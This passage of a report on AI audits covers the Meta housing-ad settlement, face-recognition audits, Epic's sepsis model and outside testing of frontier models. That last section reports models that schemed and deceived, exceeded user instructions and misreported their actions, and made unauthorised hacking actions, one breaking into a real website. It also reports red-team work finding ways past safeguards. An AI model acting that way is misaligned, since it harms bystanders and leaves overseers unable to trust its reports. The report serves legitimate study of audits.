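The US Justice Department's settlement with Meta started from a measured effect on users. The federal housing department had investigated how Facebook delivered housing adverts and charged the company with discrimination. Even if a landlord wants to reach everyone in a city, the platform's software selects who sees the advert and may show it mostly to people of one sex or race.

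In June 2022 Meta agreed to pay $115,054, then the maximum civil penalty under the Fair Housing Act and equal to roughly half a minute of its revenue that year, which was about $117 billion. The other terms, described in the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, were more demanding. Meta could no longer offer housing advertisers targeting options that directly describe or relate to characteristics protected by the Act. It also had to build a *Variance Reduction System* to narrow the gap between the people eligible to see an advert and those who saw it.

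In a simplified case, if women make up 50% of the eligible audience and 58% of the people who see the advert, the variance for sex is about 8%. Meta and the Justice Department agreed on compliance targets in January 2023, with three deadlines that year. According to the department, by 31 December the variance had to be 10% or less for sex in 91.7% of the housing adverts covered, and 10% or less for estimated race or ethnicity in 81.0% of them. These targets did not limit how far the remaining adverts could exceed 10%.

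The consultancy Guidehouse had to verify Meta's compliance as an outside reviewer. Guidehouse discloses that Meta proposed it and the department consented. The government could therefore veto the choice of auditor, a power that neither New York City nor the European Commission has. In the first reporting period, Guidehouse independently calculated the variance of each housing advert, separately for sex and estimated race. It issued its first report in June 2023 and another in October.

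Meta doesn't ask users their race, so the system estimated it from surnames and places of residence. It also added random noise to the data to protect privacy. Both the estimates and the noise can change the measured variance. If the estimates often mistake Black users for White ones, a large gap between the two groups will look smaller. Guidehouse used synthetic data to examine how sensitive the results were to these choices. This is a reasonable check, but it can't show how accurate the estimates are for Meta's real users.

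The metric also had limits that better estimates would not remove. It compares the people who saw an advert with the people the advertiser wanted to reach. If a landlord targets only a mostly White suburb and the advert reaches a representative sample of its residents, the variance is zero, but Black families elsewhere in the city never see it. Variance also doesn't measure whether landlords turn down families who did see the advert.

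Still, the settlement changed a system that people were using. Law Street Media reported that Meta built new software to control who saw housing adverts and stopped using its Special Ad Audience tool for them, which had found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers. The settlement required both changes, so their cause is clearer than that of a voluntary improvement after an audit. The review may have contributed little to the decision to build the system, but it gave Meta a reason to make the system work by each deadline.

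Court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026. The Fair Housing Act has no end date, but it doesn't require Meta to report variances. When a settlement of this kind expires, the company no longer has to meet the targets or report the measurements, so it becomes much harder for the public to find out whether the improvement lasted.

### What the three regimes show

| Criterion | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act | Meta settlement |
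|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | The employer chooses and pays; the law says little about ties beyond a financial stake | The platform chooses and pays; limits on related work, length of service and fees | Meta proposed the reviewer and the government had to agree |
| Measurability | An exact formula with no threshold | Many duties, often without a number | A number, a threshold and a date |
| Auditability | The vendor may withhold data; applicants' details are often missing | A legal right to data, premises and answers | The reviewer calculated each advert's variance itself, using estimated race |
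| Accountability | Publication, with no duty to act on the result | A published reply within a month; large fines for breaking the Act | A court judgment with deadlines |

Local Law 144 shows that a legal duty to audit can create a market for audits without making many employers publish them. The law led some employers to drop their tools and others to think harder about them, but neither effect shows that applicants were treated more fairly. The Digital Services Act is better designed to change companies' behaviour because it requires platforms to respond to audit findings. However, a favourable audit opinion is only evidence that a platform complied, and doesn't show whether its users were better off. The Meta settlement did require a change for users, but only in which adverts they saw.

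Unlike the other two, the settlement combined a metric based on real use, court oversight and a deadline. As with the pollution audits in Gujarat, these features were introduced together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The settlement also covered only one company, after a government investigation had identified a specific harm. A city could not negotiate a separate agreement with each of the thousands of employers that might use hiring tools.

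New York could still borrow parts of it. The city could add a minimum impact ratio and a deadline for meeting it, but a threshold would also give employers a stronger reason to manipulate their results, as happened with Gujarat's pollution limit. If New York required a ratio of 0.8 and left the rest of its law alone, employers could pool their data, choose favourable records or pick a lenient auditor, and many reported ratios might fall just above the minimum. A minimum would work better if employers had to report their own data separately and the city had someone other than the original auditor recalculate a random sample of the audits.

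## What voluntary audits, outside testing and certificates have changed in AI

The AI audit with the clearest before-and-after evidence was neither required by law nor requested by a company. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well three companies' software could tell men from women in photographs. A second test 15 months later measured how much the products had changed.

### Gender Shades and the companies it named

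The first audit, Gender Shades, used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. Other face datasets at the time were as little as 22.5% female and 5.4% darker-skinned, so software could score well on them and still fail many people. The researchers needed only black-box access, which they got by using each product as a paying software developer would. They sent their results privately to Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in December 2017 and published the companies' names in February 2018.

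*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the Gender Shades test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the share of faces each product assigned to the wrong sex.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
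| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% | 8.7% |

All three named companies released new versions within about six months of the private notice. IBM took 66 days, Microsoft took 189 and Face++ took 190. IBM and Microsoft mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates, so the audit very probably had some influence on those updates.

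Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so it is harder to say how much of the improvement would have happened without the audit. Amazon and Kairos may have improved just as fast from a worse start. To match IBM's improvement of 17.7 percentage points, Amazon would have had to misclassify about 49% of darker-skinned women in 2017, or about 51% to match Microsoft's. Error rates that high are possible but unlikely in a product already on sale. Kairos would have needed an error rate of only about 40% to match IBM, so its result is weaker evidence that the audit made the difference.

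The test set contained only 271 darker-skinned women, but Amazon's software misclassified 85 of them and IBM's 46, a difference too large to be due to chance. However, the researchers chose the three original companies partly for their market share, so these companies may have had more staff and money to fix the problem. The publicity may also have reached companies that the audit didn't name. Kairos's founder responded publicly, and if Kairos had already started improving, the comparison understates the audit's effect.

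Publicity and competition probably explain much of the improvement. Each named company knew that customers could compare it with two rivals, and none would have wanted to be the last to improve. This suggests that a confidential report with the same figures would have changed less. The audit itself still mattered, because the researchers deliberately made the comparison possible by naming several companies.

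The companies' own measurements could still differ widely from the auditors'. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while the follow-up found 17.0%. IBM counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence, whereas the auditors counted every answer. A customer who acted on every answer would have seen an error rate closer to the auditors' figure.

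Later tests found that the problem had shrunk in some products but not gone away. *Saving Face* (2020) compared Microsoft and Amazon with Clarifai, which nobody had publicly audited for this task. Clarifai had notably larger gaps between groups than the other two, which fits the idea that audits help, although once again there was no earlier measurement of Clarifai. With few exceptions, all three products did worst on darker-skinned and female faces.

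Progress on guessing people's sex also did not carry over to other uses of face software. In 2019 the US standards institute NIST tested 189 algorithms, many of which check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for African American and Asian faces as for white ones. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) tested whether products could find a face in degraded photographs. Among men aged up to 45, the products made 27 errors on darker-skinned faces for every 20 on lighter-skinned ones. *Two-Face* (2021) reviewed several follow-up audits and concluded that disparities had persisted. It also concluded that results varied with the date of the test, which is a reason to repeat audits regularly.

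IBM tried to make its software work on more kinds of faces, but it did so by building a large dataset from Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to this use. An audit that measures only error rates would show the result as an improvement.

In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law. *Two-Face* lists IBM's exit among the benefits of audits. But all three announcements came during nationwide protests over racial equality, and campaigners had been pressing the companies for years. The audits gave campaigners evidence, but nobody can say whether the companies would have acted without the protests.

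### A sepsis model's claimed and verified accuracy

Epic Systems supplies medical records software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Researchers usually grade such models by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Epic's information sheet listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. According to Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on almost 40,000 hospital stays and got 0.63.

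Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of 38,455 hospital stays. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, two-thirds of the total.

Epic and the Michigan team had measured different things, and Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its start to when a clinician first acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and ignored any score that came after a clinician had intervened. A hospital that read "0.76 to 0.83" would naturally have assumed that the model could warn doctors about sepsis they had not yet noticed.

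A second Michigan study tested that assumption directly, using the records of 77,000 patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* reports that the model scored 87% when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 62% when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they counted only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. According to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), doctors already suspect sepsis by the time they order tests or treatment. The model seems to have based its predictions on signs of that suspicion in the records.

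Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the statistical method, adopted an international definition of sepsis and let hospitals train the model on their own patients. These changes address much of what the Michigan team had criticised. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had started work in February 2021, before the Michigan study came out that June. If Epic's date is right, the published study can't have prompted the work, but it could still have influenced the final design, since Epic took about another year to finish. Epic describes the new version as an ordinary upgrade.

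The best evidence that the upgrade worked comes from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which ran both versions side by side on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC that Epic reported | 0.76–0.83 | 0.83–0.86 |
| AUC in the four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
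| Share of alerted patients who had sepsis, with the alert set to catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

This time, the new study confirmed the vendor's figures. The result is more credible because Singh and the new study's first author, Andrew Wong, had both worked on the study that exposed the first version's flaws.

Version 2 still raises many false alarms. To catch one case of sepsis that will begin within 12 hours, staff have to handle 21 to 35 alerts. The evaluation also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model isn't reliable for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. All four health systems had first trained the model on their own patients, so a hospital that skips this step may get worse results.

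A high AUC can depend on who is in the sample. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 2 had an AUC between 0.85 and 0.94 at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, depending on the definition of sepsis. But in 68% of the visits, the emergency department sent the patient home, and almost none of these patients had sepsis. Picking out sepsis among admitted patients is harder, and matters more to the staff who look after them. Under the definition that Epic now uses, the AUC was 0.89 for everyone but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department.

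Many patients have not benefited from the new version because their hospitals have not installed it. In August 2025, about three years after its release, 95 healthcare organisations used version 2, and more than 100 still used version 1. An auditor who looks only at the vendor's new release will therefore overestimate the effect of the change.

Wong and colleagues did not measure whether version 2 saves lives. The first version may have done some good despite its poor accuracy. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran a randomised trial in its emergency department that sent sepsis warnings to both doctors and pharmacists. Patients in the warning group got antibiotics sooner. Epic promoted that study, and Healthcare IT News covered it in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* a few months after the critical one. The two results are compatible because a weak warning can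 help if a pharmacist is ready to act on it, so a buyer would want studies of both accuracy and patient care.

### Faults that outside testers found in frontier models

For frontier models, most of the documented changes are repairs to safeguards, and most of the documentation comes from the developers.

In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body within NIST, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, by attacking it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws. A skilled attacker could have combined them with a way of hijacking the agent to take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

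The testers probably deserve credit for this fix, because OpenAI had already released the product, its own tests had missed the flaws, and the fix followed almost immediately. NIST agrees that CAISI's work led to security improvements but refers readers to the companies' blog posts for details. Press coverage adds little independent confirmation. OpenAI says that CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, while CyberScoop says OpenAI's engineers made that mistake.

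AISI worked with OpenAI for longer, from May to August 2025, looking for ways around the safeguards against using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. AISI had help that no criminal would have, including details of the design, the private reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, and an account that OpenAI had agreed not to ban.

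This produced more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI says some led to product changes, some to changes in how it enforces its rules, and some to further training of its filters. It doesn't say how many led to no change. According to OpenAI, AISI thinks the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, anyone developing a general way around them would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned them first. AISI later got past GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, which doesn't contradict this because the model and the kind of misuse were different. But it does mean a developer can't assume that lessons from one area have protected the others.

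Anthropic describes similar work with both governments in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Before and after release, the testers found several ways past the filters that screen conversations with Claude. Anthropic patched particular weaknesses and in one case redesigned the safeguards to deal with a whole class of attacks. Attackers can often get around a patch with a small variation, so a redesign should protect users for longer, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

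Outside testers sometimes change a developer's testing method rather than its model. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained a copy to be as dangerous as possible to estimate what a criminal could do with it. Few outsiders had the resources to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked them to review it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that their comments changed the final procedure, and that the company published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. This disclosure lets readers see what the reviewers achieved. OpenAI made it voluntarily, whereas large online platforms in the EU have to do much the same after an audit.

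In May 2025 Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, even inside the company, because its tests had found so much scheming and deception. Anthropic published the advice, continued training and released a later version. It also said that its own staff had seen much the same behaviour at about the same time. If so, Anthropic might have fixed the problem without Apollo, and the main effect of the outside test was to inform the public. Anthropic believed that the final model largely no longer behaved this way, but had not repeated all of Apollo's tests on it.

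| Outside tester | What changed | Who reports the change | Confirmation from outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, on ChatGPT Agent | A safeguard | OpenAI | NIST, in general terms |
| AISI, on OpenAI's biological safeguards | Safeguards and their enforcement | OpenAI | AISI's opinion, in OpenAI's words |
| CAISI and AISI, on Claude's filters | Safeguards, including one redesign | Anthropic | NIST, in general terms |
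| Reviewers of gpt-oss | A test method and its documentation | OpenAI | Readers can check the published list of recommendations |
| Apollo, on an early Claude Opus 4 | The model's training | Anthropic | Apollo's warning is public; the repair rests on Anthropic's tests |

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face doesn't belong in this table, because its agreed scope left out OpenAI's planned fixes.

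These cases may overstate how often developers fix what outsiders find, because companies choose which cases to describe. OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts of government testing on the same day, and both accounts are about successes. OpenAI's standard contracts in late 2025 also required testers to get its written approval before publishing, and treated test results from unreleased models as confidential. The company says it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy, but a tester with an embarrassing finding would still have needed its permission to publish. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues complained more broadly that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

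Developers could publish yearly totals without describing any unrepaired flaw. A short table could show how many serious flaws outsiders reported, how many of those the company already knew about, the median time to a fix and how many fixes passed a second test. This would be much better evidence than another dozen success stories. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent analysis of how many audits take place and how good they are, and that analysis could naturally start with these totals.

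### Whether outside testing affects releases

Delaying or cancelling a model costs a developer far more than repairing a filter. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that tests had found the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then misreport what it had done.

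*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the company's own researchers raised the concerns during internal testing. The model was more capable than its predecessors but less honest about its actions. Outside reports about OpenAI's earlier agents and a summer of bad publicity may have made its managers more cautious. Still, the most expensive safety decision covered here seems to have come from inside the company, so auditors have reason to examine internal testing as well as the finished model.

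On 30 November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if progress was not good enough by January. AISI had seen unauthorised hacking by Claude Mythos 5 in the summer, but Anthropic had also found incidents itself, so it is unclear whether AISI's finding caused the delay.

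Developers can also release models without outside testing. In September, Anthropic for the first time did not submit a model to AISI before release, Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that AISI would not be able to test new models from either company, but AISI later tested a version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 before its release.

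These gaps matter for safety, and they also make the record harder to judge. If developers submit only some models, the published repairs come only from models they were willing to have tested. Nobody knows what AISI would have found in Mythos 5.1, or whether Anthropic would have delayed the release to fix it.

Outside tests can themselves cause harm. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) described two incidents in which its models had exceeded the limits of outside tests. AISI had deliberately given its test agents internet access and found 19 actions that it had not authorised, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by another company's models. Irregular, a security firm, had meant to keep its tests offline but set them up wrongly. A made-up target in one exercise had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real site.

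OpenAI responded by promising to review how it arranges outside tests, including the rules on internet access, passwords, monitoring and when to stop. Stricter rules should protect bystanders, but they may also give developers more control over what testers can try. Letting a developer refuse any test it considers risky could greatly reduce the independence of testing, while a written limit on which systems a model may touch would reduce it very little.

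### Whether certified companies have fewer incidents

Certificates for AI are so new that few companies have held one long enough for a useful comparison. Rapid gains in model capability also make it hard to compare a company's record before and after certification. In the summer of 2026, about a year and a half after announcing its ISO/IEC 42001 certification, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Earlier models were much less able to break into anything, so incidents could have become more common even if the certified management system had prevented some. Researchers would need to compare Anthropic with an uncertified developer that had similarly capable models over the same months, but frontier developers differ in what they report.

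The cases of outside testing offer some indirect evidence about certificates. In each, someone examined the product or how the company tested it and found a specific fault. AIUC-1's product tests could lead to repairs in the same way, but ISO/IEC 42001 can lead to them only if the company's own procedures uncover faults. Neither certificate would necessarily produce the public comparison that put pressure on IBM and Microsoft. A vendor that fails can quietly repair its product or give up on the certificate, and its customers may never find out.

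Insurers could eventually provide better evidence. An insurer that covers a thousand companies' AI systems can see which companies hold certificates and which make claims. It also loses money if it gives discounts for a certificate that doesn't reduce losses, so it has a reason to analyse the data properly. As with Cyber Essentials, it would have to allow for selection effects.

But an insurer that excludes AI from its policies collects no such data. Some insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude it, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject those requests quickly. They also want governments that buy from frontier developers to require insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Two of the paper's contributors work for AIUC, which would gain from more demand for AI insurance and certificates. But the proposal would also help researchers by creating claims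 records for both certified and uncertified companies.

Those records would still miss some of the harm. A business that loses money when an AI agent deletes its files will probably make a claim, but a wrongly rejected job applicant probably won't.
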